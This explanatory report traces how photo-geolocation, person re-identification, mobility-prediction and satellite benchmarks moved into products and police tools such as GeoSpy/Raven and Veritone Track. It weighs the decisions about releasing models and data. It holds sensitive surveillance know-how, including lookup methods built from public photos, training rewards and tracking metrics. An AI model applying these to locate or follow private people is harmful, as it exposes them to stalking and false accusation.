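Haas and colleagues built the image-reading part of the system on CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million images and captions to tell which caption belongs to which image. They continued this training on Street View images, with captions generated from map data. A caption might include the region, the climate, and the fact that people there drive on the left. Some captions also included the month, so that the model would not learn to treat all snow as a sign of the far north.

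The last step looks up similar places, much as IM2GPS did. Within each cell, the program groups the training photos into clusters of nearby locations and stores an average description of each cluster. For a new photo, it takes the five most probable cells, finds the cluster in each that looks most like the photo, and combines that similarity with the cell's probability to choose one cluster. It then picks the single most similar location in that cluster, so its final answer is always a place from the training data.

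### How good PIGEON was

On 5,000 Street View locations it had not seen, PIGEON placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km and 92% in the right country. Its median error was 44 km. Haas and colleagues also entered it in 458 GeoGuessr matches against people who did not know they were playing a machine, and it outperformed even the game's top division, the best 0.01% of players. It then won all six games against Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known professionals.

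These results are weaker evidence about ordinary photos than they seem. PIGEON used four views of each place, while a photo on social media usually shows one. When Haas and colleagues removed parts of the system step by step, going from four views to one reduced accuracy more than any other change, and the median error rose from 61 to 131 km. Street View also contains clues that phone photos lack. For example, GeoGuessr players recognise Ghana by a piece of tape on the roof rack of Google's car, and a model trained on Street View could learn to use similar clues. Only 5.4% of PIGEON's guesses fell within 1 km, and the lookup step accounted for most of those.

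The group trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, to locate single photos of any kind, and it was one of the best geolocation models of 2024. Most of its training data came from the Placing Task, a contest that began with people sorting their holiday videos. The contest's 2016 dataset supplied 4,166,186 Flickr images. On about 3,000 varied Flickr photos, PIGEOTTO placed 36.7% within 25 km of their true locations. On a harder set of Street View images, where 92% of the locations were new to the model, it placed 9.2% within that distance, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier model.

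The table compares five models on the 237 photos from the IM2GPS test, using figures from Weyand and colleagues and from Haas and colleagues.

| Model | Within 25 km | Within 750 km | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS (2008) | about 12% | about 23% | National Science Foundation and Google |
| PlaNet (2016) | 24.5% | 53.6% | Google |
| TransLocator (2022) | 48.1% | 75.6% | US Department of Defense |
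| GeoDecoder (2023) | 50.2% | 80.0% | US Army |
| PIGEOTTO (2024) | 40.9% | 82.3% | No military contracts |

Haas and colleagues believed that theirs was the first leading geolocation paper in five years without military funding, though they did not name a funder of their own. At close range, both military-funded models beat PIGEOTTO on this test. The lead of nine percentage points amounts to only 22 of the 237 photos, and PIGEOTTO did better than either model within 25 km on the larger Flickr set. Still, the results show that the US armed forces had paid for models of about this quality before the Stanford group decided what to release.

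### What the Stanford group released

Haas and colleagues published their code "for academic validation" and withheld the weights. They argued that accurate geolocation could help journalists, teachers and self-driving cars, but that researchers should consider the risk of misuse as the technology became more precise. They also withheld the dataset for privacy and safety reasons, and consider requests for access case by case, according to the group's *PIGEON* project page (2024). They had already worked with INTERPOL on a criminal investigation, and the restriction let them choose which investigators to help.

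Three of the four authors had been less cautious with an earlier model, StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP that they had trained further on 1.1 million street images from 101 countries. They uploaded its weights to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 January 2023, under the account name geolocal, as the upload history in geolocal's *StreetCLIP* (2023) shows. geolocal's *Model Card for StreetCLIP* bars commercial use and discourages attempts to locate people's private photos, but nothing in a downloaded file enforces either. The page has recorded 17,187 downloads in a single month.

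Releasing StreetCLIP added less capability than this number suggests. On the IM2GPS photos, StreetCLIP placed 28.3% within 25 km of the correct location, while OpenAI's original CLIP, which was already freely available, placed 27.0% with the same method. PIGEOTTO, a related model that the same group later withheld, placed 40.9%.

### The open alternative

At the same conference, a French-led team made the opposite choice and released 5.1 million street images from 225 countries and territories, along with its code and trained models (Astruc, Dufour and colleagues, *OpenStreetView-5M*). The images came from Mapillary, where volunteers share street photos under a licence that allows reuse with credit. Most earlier street datasets were closed because Google charges about $1,000 for 150,000 Street View images and does not let researchers pass them on. French public bodies funded the research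 and supplied the computing time.

The team designed the benchmark so that no training image lies within 1 km of a test image, and no continuous run of pictures by one contributor appears in both sets. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising a street or a particular car. Astruc and colleagues list journalism, forensics and historical research as fields likely to benefit, but don't discuss misuse in the main text.

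One of their experiments shows what someone could do with public resources alone. For each test photo, they used StreetCLIP to find the most similar of the 4.9 million training pictures and took that picture's location as the answer. This gave the right country for 73.4% of photos and the right city for 19.9%, compared with 68.0% and 5.9% for the team's own best model, which took a good deal of training. The same lookup with the original CLIP got 72.8% and 19.3%, so most of the benefit came from the collection of photos with known locations. StreetCLIP's specialised weights added less than a percentage point.

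The Stanford group treated the weights as the dangerous part, but for this method an open dataset mattered more. Mapillary's pictures were already public, though, so Astruc and colleagues mainly saved others the work of selecting and cleaning them. The dataset also came out after GeoSpy launched, so GeoSpy cannot have begun with it.

### How GeoSpy began

*AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025) reports that Heinen was working as an AI research engineer at a defence company when he introduced GeoSpy on Reddit in about August 2023. The only evidence of where the idea came from is what Heinen and a business partner have said. In GeoSpy's *Why America’s Heroes Deserve the Most Advanced AI* (2025), Heinen writes that he came across a paper about photo geolocation "by chance" and built his own version over a few days, but he does not name the paper. *Places & Faces*, a promotional article by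 Bee Maps, which supplies his firm with street images, says that PIGEON inspired him.

The dates fit, because the PIGEON preprint had appeared only weeks earlier. A few days is also plausible, because StreetCLIP took only about 12 hours to train on four graphics processors, and an engineer who started from CLIP could have built something similar. But neither account explains how much of PIGEON's design went into GeoSpy. Heinen may have followed the paper closely, or learned from it mainly that the problem was now solvable.

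Heinen reports that the free site had a million users within three months, and peaked at two million users and about 120,000 searches a day. Some people used it to cheat at GeoGuessr, and others to look for fugitives or stolen property. He also says police in the Midwest located a trafficking victim from a live video filmed in a moving car. GeoSpy suggested an area from the view through the back window, and licence plate readers there picked up the car. The company does not name the police force, so outsiders cannot check the story.

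404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* reported in January 2025 that some members of the public had asked for help finding specific women, and that Heinen had pushed back aggressively. He closed the public tool after 404 Media contacted him for comment. He says he shut it down early that year to concentrate on police and government work, where he saw the most impact, and doesn't mention the stalking requests. His explanation may be true, but the timing suggests that the reporters' questions at least hastened the decision.

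### The police purchases

The evidence for the police's interest is much better, because it comes from their own emails. *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (Cox, 2025) describes emails that 404 Media obtained through a public records request. In October 2024 an official in the Los Angeles Police Department's Robbery-Homicide division asked about a single licence. Heinen quoted a price of $5,000 a year for 350 searches. The official replied that any purchase was about a year away.

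The department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office both bought access, according to 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* (2026). These were the first confirmed police purchases. Both agencies planned to use the tool in criminal investigations, and the sheriff's office wrote that its Cyber Crimes Bureau was piloting it and that early tests showed promise for finding leads. The emails show that the agencies bought the product, but not that it has solved a case.

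In April 2026 Graylark Technologies, Heinen's company, renamed GeoSpy as Raven. Graylark's *From pixels to intelligence* (2026) describes Raven as the "same model" from the same team. The company now offers it only to verified agencies and investigative teams. In its marketing, Graylark claims that Raven can find a street address to within three metres, or identify a car from a blurred corner of its bumper, and quotes an unnamed deputy chief who credits it with helping to catch a fugitive in under 20 minutes. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried GeoSpy and told Cox that it had not been very accurate. He warned that it could lead to false accusations.

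Finding an address is also a different task from the one PIGEON performed. The early GeoSpy gave only a rough location, according to Bee Maps. To locate photos to within metres, Graylark developed Superbolt, which searches millions of street-level photos for small details such as the shape of a window. Bee Maps says that a police force can send out its own cameras to get more recent pictures of its area. This part of the product depends on having a recent photo of the right street, which a developer could not get from reading about PIGEON.

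### What withholding the weights prevented

The Stanford group's decision to withhold its model's weights did not keep photo geolocation from the public for long. Within weeks of the preprint, anyone could upload a picture to GeoSpy for free. If Heinen's account is right, the published method was enough for an experienced engineer to build the tool, and the weights would only have saved him some work and perhaps made his first version more accurate.

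The decision mattered more for people without such skills. A stalker who can't train a model needs either the weights or a website. The owner of a website can refuse requests or shut it down, as Heinen eventually did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If PIGEOTTO's weights had been public, closing GeoSpy would have left a strong substitute in circulation. So withholding them probably did some good, although StreetCLIP was still available and general-purpose AI models were learning to locate photos too.

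Police and intelligence agencies lost little, because the Stanford group was willing to help them in selected cases and the agencies had other sources. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and imagery for the US government, has experimented with published neural networks to locate photos from social media, according to Intelligence Community News' *NGA releases BIG-R BAA Topic 4*. IARPA is planning LocUS, a programme to identify where indoor and outdoor video clips were filmed, for uses that include hostage recovery and law enforcement. According to IARPA's *LocUS DRAFT program overview* (2025), independent teams will test the software on data that developers never see. IARPA intends to keep this benchmark private, unlike the field's early benchmarks, which were open.

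The Stanford group could have held back the method as well. That might have delayed GeoSpy, since Heinen credits a paper with giving him the idea. But Google had published the cell-based approach in 2016, CLIP was free to download, and Flickr and Mapillary had millions of photos with coordinates. Another engineer could have combined them without reading about PIGEON, so withholding the method would probably only have delayed such a tool, perhaps briefly.

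## Do location benchmarks still matter now that general AI models can locate photos?

GPT-4.1, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, locates some kinds of photo better than PIGEOTTO, the specialised model whose weights the Stanford group withheld. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on IM2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 Flickr photos, and it placed 19.1% within 1 km of the true location. *SpotAgent* (2026) lists 11.3% for PIGEOTTO on the same test. If general models pick up this capability anyway, another location benchmark may add little. But researchers can now also train general models on photos with known coordinates, using a program to score the guesses. This training has more than doubled the share of photos that some small, freely available models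 place within 1 km of the true location.

### How general models learn geography

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers train it on huge numbers of web pages and captioned images, many of which name the place in a picture or describe what a country's road signs look like. Most developers keep their training data secret, but the developers of Idefics, an open model, published theirs. Grainge and colleagues trace Idefics's knowledge of places to general collections such as Wikipedia and LAION, a set of captioned web images. Idefics named the right country for 70.1% of photos on average, but it usually failed to give coordinates.

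*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro traced a photo to Gambir station in Jakarta. Two phrases on signs pointed to Indonesia or Malaysia. The name Gambir, the initials of the Indonesian railway company and the National Monument in the distance then identified the station. One such clue can be enough to locate a photo, but without one the model is often far off. About half of Gemini's guesses in the test were within roughly 1 km, but the average error was 141 km.

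### Social media photos and street scenes

Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of photos. In their most quoted result, GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photos within 1 km of the correct location on GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 images chosen to resemble social media posts. About 85% of those images contain text, which probably helps. Every model's score on this set is a whole percentage, which suggests that the researchers used only about 100 of the images. If so, gaps of a few points between models mean little.

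On 500 street scenes from the French-led team's OpenStreetView-5M dataset, GPT-4.1 was again the best model but placed only 11.6% within 100 km, a far looser limit. The team's simple lookup in its own training images had found the right city for 19.9%. So on ordinary roads, a lookup in a dedicated dataset probably still beat the general models of early 2025.

Zhang and Cheng got a much better result from street images: Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% within 1 km of their true location. Their 300 panoramas came from the world's 1,000 most populous cities and showed all four directions, while OpenStreetView-5M includes many rural roads. The poor scores therefore seem to apply to places with few clues rather than to street photos in general.

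Refusals also lower some benchmark scores, although a model that refuses may still be able to locate the photo. In the 25-model study, OpenAI's o3 named the right city more often than any other model, but it gave no usable coordinates for 33.1% of the photos. The figure for o4-mini was 61.4%, largely because it declined to help.

### The best results from 2026

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 models in an offline copy of Google Street View, where a model can turn, zoom and walk down the road. They included 42 rounds from GeoGuessr's world finals, and scored each guess as the game is thought to do:

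score = 5,000 × exp(−d / 1,492)

Here d is the error in kilometres. Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, did best of the models, averaging 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. The comparison is rough because the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

Claude scored higher still, with 4,646 points (about 110 km), when Mao and colleagues took away its ability to move. Most of the retested models also improved, mainly because they no longer ran out of steps before answering. Failure to answer affected the ranking a good deal. Across all models, 45.7% of attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model gave up or ran out of steps. The averages therefore understate how well many of these models can locate a photo when they make a guess.

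The models are worse at showing their evidence than at finding the location. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from AI models with 800 from champion-level GeoGuessr players. Large closed models such as Gemini and GPT-5 rivalled the experts at locating photos but lagged behind them in explaining their answers. Small open models explained only slightly better than a language model that was given the location and made up an explanation without seeing the photo. This matters for police work because an officer who can't check the reasoning behind a lead has a harder time noticing that it is wrong.

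### What search and image tools add

A zoom tool lets a model read a small sign, and a web search can turn the name on it into an address. Reverse image search looks for similar pictures online. These tools help most when the photo contains something specific to look up.

In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without web search on EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 images. For 500 of them, a model only has to choose the right country from four options, and search slightly lowered accuracy on average. The other 310 come from online videos in which people explain how they located a picture, and search helped on these. On the YouTube images that required coordinates, it raised the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed within 1 km from 58% to 66%. Because the videos that give the answers are public, a search could sometimes have found the answer directly. On images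 from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, the same model with search placed only 6.4% within 1 km.

Mao and colleagues also found that search had mixed effects. It nearly doubled the championship score of Kimi K2.5, which often declined to guess without it, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 rounds because it used up its steps searching.

A photo's caption can matter more than any of these tools. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested ten models on KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 street images from South Korea. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 15.9% of the images within 1 km of their true location from the image alone, 16.6% with an everyday caption, and 56.5% with a caption that mentioned the place or somewhere nearby.

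### The case that a new benchmark adds little

The best evidence for this view comes from free models that nobody has adapted to the task. *SpotAgent* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba, placed about a quarter of the IM2GPS3k photos within 25 km of where they were taken. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, its successor of similar size, slightly above PIGEOTTO's 36.7%. On photos like these, someone who obtained PIGEOTTO's withheld weights today would gain little over a model that anyone can download.

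On YFCC4k, a harder set of everyday scenes with fewer landmarks, the specialised model PIGEOTTO still placed 23.7% of photos within 25 km of their true location, compared with 10.8% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. General training has therefore not made specialised training redundant, at least for small models.

The newest benchmarks are also small. GeoGuesser Bench has 282 tasks, EarthWhere has 810 images and KoreaGEO has 1,080, while the PIGEOTTO model was trained on more than four million images. A developer could use the new sets to check a model's progress, but they contain too little data to teach it much geography.

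This argument is weakest in assuming that the capability is a by-product. The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies deliberately trained on located photos. If they did, datasets of located photos may have contributed to the models that now seem to make such datasets unnecessary.

### Coordinates as an automatic reward

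In reinforcement learning, a model tries an answer, receives a score and becomes more likely to give answers that score well. Scoring is often difficult because many questions have no answer that a program can check. When a photo's coordinates are known, a program can score a guess by measuring how far away it was. *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025) described training with known countries and cities, and later papers based the score on distance.

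Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, set the reward r for an error of d kilometres as follows:

- r = 1 − 0.5 × d/750, up to 750 km
- r = 0.5 − 0.3 × (d − 750)/1,750, from 750 to 2,500 km
- r = 0.2 − 0.2 × (d − 2,500)/17,500, beyond that

An answer gets no reward unless it contains exactly one readable pair of coordinates. The model makes several guesses for each photo, and training compares each guess's reward with the average. Suppose four guesses miss by 10, 300, 1,000 and 5,000 km. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.80, 0.46 and 0.17, which average about 0.6. Training therefore makes the first two guesses more likely and the other two less likely. If every guess gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that photo, so Wu and colleagues prepared a set of 200,000 harder photos, all more than 200 km from the popular places that a small model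 already recognised.

Their finished model placed 18.1% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 1 km, compared with 5.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started from. Much of this gain probably came before any reinforcement learning. On a smaller model, where they measured the stages separately, ordinary training on 500,000 photos with known locations raised the share from 4.5% to 12.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 14.8%. When they used only 10,000 photos for reinforcement learning, accuracy within 1 km fell slightly. The method seems to need a large collection of photos with known locations, which the small new benchmarks do not provide.

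Li and colleagues, some of whom work at Tencent, gave a model zoom, web search and reverse image search. They based its location reward on the distances at which benchmarks traditionally report accuracy (1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km), so the benchmark's scoring rule became a training goal. They also rewarded the model for identifying useful search results, using a measure chosen to give no credit for marking every result as useful.

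In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B found search results that correctly identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park in New York. Before the training, the model dismissed them because the buildings looked like Chicago, but afterward it used them to identify the right location.

The table shows results on IM2GPS3k, from Li and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
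| PIGEOTTO | 11.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as downloaded | 5.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after both stages of training | 18.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as downloaded | 10.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, as downloaded | 8.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after ordinary training on located photos | 18.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after reinforcement learning with search tools | 22.5% | 48.3% |

Some of the improvement in Qwen3-VL-4B came from getting it to answer more often, since before training it gave usable coordinates for only 71.3% of the photos. Among the photos it answered, the share it placed within 25 km rose from about 45% to 49% with training. The share within 1 km rose from about 12% to 23%, so training also made the model considerably more precise. Reverse image search may have helped more here than it would with a private photo, because the test photos come from Flickr and some may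 be online with their locations.

Both teams took their training photos from MP16-Pro, a relabelled version of the 2016 Placing Task dataset that PIGEOTTO had also used. Withdrawing the dataset now would have little effect on the copies researchers already have.

This kind of training matters most for people who want to run a model themselves, which means no company can refuse their requests. With search tools, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B placed a larger share of the IM2GPS3k photos within 1 km of where they were taken than GPT-4.1 did from the images alone.

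### How researchers justify releasing their work

In EarthWhere's ethics statement, Qian and colleagues wrote that they wanted to probe what models can do, not to help with surveillance, and named stalking and illicit tracking among the risks. They excluded images with personally identifying information and removed hidden metadata. They also promised usage terms that discourage misuse, and suggested that access be recommended only for vetted researchers. Yet they announced an open release on GitHub and hoped in their conclusion that the benchmark would "drive sustained progress". A benchmark that helps researchers improve models will also improve the capability that could be used for stalking and illicit tracking, although 810 images are unlikely to improve it by much.

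KoreaGEO is more directly connected to privacy. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission helped fund it, and ordinary users can act on its most useful finding, that a revealing caption matters more than the choice of model. Wang, Shao and Kim prohibit misuse. They also release coordinates instead of the images, which they explain mainly as a way to follow Google's rules for Street View. Withholding the images offers little protection against misuse, because anyone can use the coordinates to request them from Google.

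*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of ordinary chatbots underestimate what a determined attacker could do. To measure the danger, the researchers built a stronger system, an agent that judges how hard a photo is and then chooses among tools such as reverse image search. On 349 photos that it rated difficult, the agent named the right country for 40.1% and the right city for 11.7%, compared with 35.5% and 9.7% for o3 alone. That is about 16 more photos with the right country and 7 more with the right city. On moderately difficult photos it did slightly worse than o3. The results give some support to the warning about attackers, but the agent would give an attacker only a modest advantage over o3 alone.

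Some papers present better geolocation as an ordinary research goal. In *GeoVista*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) released a benchmark and trained an agent with a reward of 1 point for the right country, 2 for the right province or state and 4 for the right city. They report that their agent, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, matches GPT-5 on most of their measures. Mao and colleagues likewise offer their Street View environment for training as well as testing, and their main text does not discuss misuse. The environment's 282 tasks are few for training, but the task set is configurable, so a developer with more panoramas could expand it.

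## Do contests on tracking people, predicting movement and reading aerial images follow the same path?

NVIDIA distributes a trained model that recognises the same person on different cameras. NVIDIA's *ReIdentificationNet Model Card* describes the model as "ready for commercial use" and lists its training data. Some of the data came from Market-1501, a benchmark that researchers published in 2015, and the rest from the AI City Challenge, a yearly contest that NVIDIA helps to run. The link from benchmark to product is clearer here than in the histories of NtechLab and GeoSpy. There seems to be no similar record for contests on predicting people's movements. Most of the contests on satellite images followed a different path because defence bodies set them up.

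### Matching people by body and clothing

Person re-identification means recognizing the same person across different cameras by body and clothing, usually without the face. A detector first crops each person from the video. A neural network then turns each cropped image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software treats two images as showing the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Intel's free OpenVINO toolkit includes a model for this, *person-reidentification-retail-0286*, which uses 256 numbers per image.

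NVIDIA's training template uses a common method called triplet loss. Each step compares an image a with another image p of the same person and an image n of somebody else:

loss = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin that the developer chooses. Suppose the margin is 0.3, the two images of the same person are 0.5 apart, and the stranger's image is 0.6 away. The loss is 0.2, so training pulls the matching pair closer and pushes the stranger's image further away. The loss reaches zero once the stranger's image is at least 0.3 further away than the matching image.

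This method needs footage of many people from more than one camera, with labels that match each person across cameras. This data is harder to find than face photos. Web photos of celebrities often come with names, but security footage does not, so someone has to match the people in it by hand. A public dataset may therefore add more here than it did in face recognition, where NtechLab already had plenty of its own photos.

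### Market-1501

*Scalable Person Re-identification* (2015), by Zheng, Shen and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Microsoft Research and the University of Texas at San Antonio, describes a dataset collected with six cameras in front of a campus supermarket. It has 32,668 images of 1,501 people, plus 500,000 distractors. Earlier researchers had mostly cropped each person from the images by hand, but Zheng and colleagues used an automatic detector, which sometimes missed part of a body, as it would in a working system.

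They presented re-identification as "a special task of image search", but their score rewards software for finding most of a person's appearances, which is what someone reconstructing that person's route needs. Each person they searched for had an average of 14.8 correct matches from other cameras, and they argued that a perfect method should find them all. They therefore added mean average precision, or mAP, to the usual rank-1 rate. For each search, average precision takes the share of results that are correct down to each correct match, then averages those shares. If a person appears twice in the gallery and the software ranks the two images first and second, the average precision is 1. If it ranks them first and fifth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/5) ÷ 2 = 0.7. The rank-1 rate is the same in both cases because the first result is correct.

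With one query image, the best method in the 2015 paper put a correct match first in 34.4% of searches and reached an mAP of 14.1%. Intel's ready-made model scores 94.8% and 83.7% on the same measures. Market-1501 has become the standard benchmark, according to *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026), but it is easier than newer ones such as MSMT17, which covers 15 cameras, 4,101 people and different kinds of weather. Because Market-1501 was filmed at one supermarket entrance, a high score on it is weaker evidence of how well a model would track people across a whole city. Researchers also relied on DukeMTMC, which Duke University has since retracted.

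As with geolocation, some of this capability now comes from general training. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) reports that a model trained on videos without people in them reached an mAP of 23.5% on Market-1501, though its starting weights may have come from training on photos that included people. That score is higher than the best single-image result from 2015 but far below that of Intel's dedicated model, so labelled images of people still make a large difference.

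### The AI City Challenge

NVIDIA and a group of universities have run the AI City Challenge since 2017. It started with simple vehicle counting, according to *Traffic Anomaly Reasoning (TAR)*, a paper from Santa Clara University, which maintains the contest's scoring servers. By 2020 the organisers were asking teams to recognise and follow vehicles across a city, and 315 teams from 37 countries took part. *The 4th AI City Challenge* (Naphade, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the aim as making cities "smarter and safer". The contest later moved on to tracking people. Its 2023 edition included the people-tracking data that NVIDIA used for its model, and *The 9th AI City Challenge* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists public safety among the contest's purposes, alongside transport and industrial automation.

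The tracking score is called HOTA, for Higher Order Tracking Accuracy:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA measures how well the software finds people and objects, and AssA measures how well it keeps the same identity attached to each one. The overall score is the square root of their product, so a system has to be good at both to do well. A system that detects people well (0.9) but often gives them a new identity when they walk into another camera's view (0.4) scores √0.36, or 0.6.

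*Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The best was 81.2 in 2024, when teams only had to locate people on the floor, and 69.9 in 2025, when they had to draw three-dimensional boxes around people, robots and forklifts. The 2025 winner used depth measurements and could use later frames of the recording. A system led by NVIDIA's own researchers scored 67.3 using only ordinary video and past frames, which is much closer to how a live camera network operates. That score may include the contest's 10% bonus for live methods, in which case it would be 61.2 without the bonus. The reason to suspect this is that another team's score in the same table is exactly 10% higher than the one Tang and colleagues published.

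The tracking contest shows that a dataset can spread much further than the contest itself. Until 2025 the organisers protected all their datasets with passwords, and in 2024 they received 726 requests to take part. In 2025 they put several datasets on Hugging Face, where people downloaded them more than 30,000 times before the deadline. Only 11 teams entered the tracking contest, and nine entered the other contest whose data Tang and colleagues identify as public. One person can download a dataset many times, and many of the files probably went unused, but the organisers no longer know who has them.

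NVIDIA generated most of the people in these data with simulation software, which also produced the labels. For the 2026 test, Wang and colleagues filmed real people in two warehouses, got signed consent from each person, and kept the footage on the scoring server. They write that nobody may use the dataset to surveil real individuals, but its Creative Commons licence normally allows any use with credit. Training on synthetic people avoids the consent problem within the dataset, but the resulting tracker can still follow real people.

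### Searching for a person by description

The 2026 AI City Challenge has a new task in which software finds a person from a written description of their appearance and actions (Tang, 2026, *10th AI City Challenge Accepted as an ECCV 2026 Workshop*). According to *SCOUT* (2026), the training data are 1,013,605 artificial images with captions, and the test uses 36,773 real photographs. Each of the 1,978 test captions matches one photograph. Half describe ordinary behaviour, such as playing, and half describe something unusual, such as a person lying down or being struck.

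*Synthetic-to-Real Text-Based Person Anomaly Search via Multi-Model Retrieval Fusion and Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026) includes a leaderboard snapshot from a contest to match captions to photographs of people. Even the fifth-placed team ranked the right photograph first for 93.7% of the captions. The organisers released no labelled photographs of real people, so artificial ones were apparently enough to reach this accuracy. A hospital could use such a search to find someone who has collapsed, and police could use it to find a protester from a witness's description.

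The software may not work this well on a city's cameras. As in FERET and MegaFace, the right answer was always in the collection, so the score does not measure false alarms. A model that does well in one city may also be 50% less accurate in another, according to Milestone Systems' *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026). In another of the 2026 tasks, models trained on traffic video from an American city had to detect objects elsewhere, including in a European city.

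### The police's tracking software

NVIDIA's model card shows that public benchmark data went into a commercial product, but it does not list any customers. NVIDIA designed the model to run inside its video analysis software and lets users train it further on their own footage. The model could help a shop study how customers move around or help police follow someone through a station.

The best-documented police product came instead from Vision Semantics. Queen Mary University of London's computer vision group, led by Shaogang Gong, founded the company in 2007, eight years before Market-1501 appeared. The company developed re-identification software for law enforcement, according to the university's *Person Re-Identification (ReID) Software*. The university says in *New technology helps re-identify people in videos* that the software processed 21,000 hours of surveillance video in 30 hours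 during an Australian investigation and helped solve a murder.

Veritone, an American AI company, bought Vision Semantics in 2022 and used its technology in a product now called Track. American police have been using Track to follow people without recognising their faces, as Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* reported in 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union said Track was the first nonbiometric tracking system it had seen in use at scale in the United States, and that it raised similar privacy concerns to face recognition. A Veritone manager replied that Track is not a general surveillance tool and is meant to help investigators find the important parts of a video faster. Track also follows vehicles. The same manager told StateScoop (2024) that police wanted to do this without relying on licence plates, which criminals often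 remove or change. Matching vehicles between cameras had been a task in the AI City Challenge since at least 2020.

Market-1501 cannot have started this business. Gong's university group, like most in the field, later tested methods on the benchmark, but it is unknown whether the commercial software improved as a result. The documented route from the benchmark to a product and the documented police use of re-identification therefore involve different companies.

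### Predicting where people will go

Human mobility prediction uses someone's past locations to forecast where they will be next. Planners can use the forecasts to estimate demand for taxis or decide where to move shared bicycles, according to *Personalized human mobility prediction for HuMob challenge* (2023). Companies that hold location records usually keep them private, which makes methods hard to compare. The 2023 HuMob Challenge addressed this with data from Yahoo Japan.

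The data cover 100,000 people in a Japanese metropolitan area over 90 days. They give each person's position at half-hour intervals as a cell in a 200-by-200 grid, with each cell 500 metres across, rather than as exact coordinates. Entrants received complete records for most people and had to fill in the last 15 days for the rest, in one task for normal times and in another for an emergency. The 2023 winner adapted BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, to fill in missing locations.

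The organisers used two scores to compare each person's predicted route with that person's real route. GEO-BLEU compares short sequences of places in the two routes and gives partial credit for nearby cells. Dynamic time warping lines up the routes, allowing for small differences in timing, and adds up the distances between them. Totals would be enough for a planner who wants to know how many people will use a bridge, so the contest measured a more personal capability than some of its stated uses require. Individual forecasts still have a civilian purpose, since a planner can add them up to test how journeys connect.

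The grid protects people fairly well against someone who looks at only one point. A cell covers 25 hectares, which in a dense city can include thousands of homes, and the records contain no names. The organisers also withheld the dates and the name of the city.

It protects people much less well against someone who already knows a little about them. A record can contain up to 4,320 half-hour positions. Few people share the same home cell, work cell and weekend trips, so a colleague who worked out which city the map showed might be able to pick out one person's record and see where that person went for the rest of the 90 days. One HuMob entrant built a separate model for each person, assuming that everyone's movements are unique. If that is true, removing names cannot make the records fully anonymous.

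The organisers relied on rules to cover this risk. According to *Metropolitan Scale and Longitudinal Dataset of Anonymized Human Mobility Trajectories* (2023), teams had to give their members' names and institutions, wait for approval, and agree not to re-identify anyone. These rules and the grid protect only the people in the dataset. A phone company or a government could train the winning method on records with names attached and forecast the movements of identifiable people.

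There appears to be no record of a HuMob entry being used operationally, for city planning or for policing. The known later use is in further research. For example, *Classical Feature Embeddings Help in BERT-Based Human Mobility Prediction* (2025) uses data from the 2023 and 2024 contests to test whether models improve when given information about the shops and services in each cell. An agency with access to phone records might gain a better forecasting method from this work, but it would already have the records, which are more sensitive than the method.

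### Contests that defence bodies commissioned

The satellite contests started much closer to military and intelligence work. The paper *SpaceNet* (2018) describes an earlier series of satellite challenges, several of which took place within about two years. The table also includes two later contests.

| Contest | Organiser | Task | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle satellite contest (2016–17) | Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Outline buildings, roads, crops and vehicles | Overlap with the true outlines |
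| Functional Map of the World (2017) | IARPA | Say what a building or site is for | Weighted F1 |
| xView (2018) | The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Find and name objects of 60 kinds | Mean average precision |
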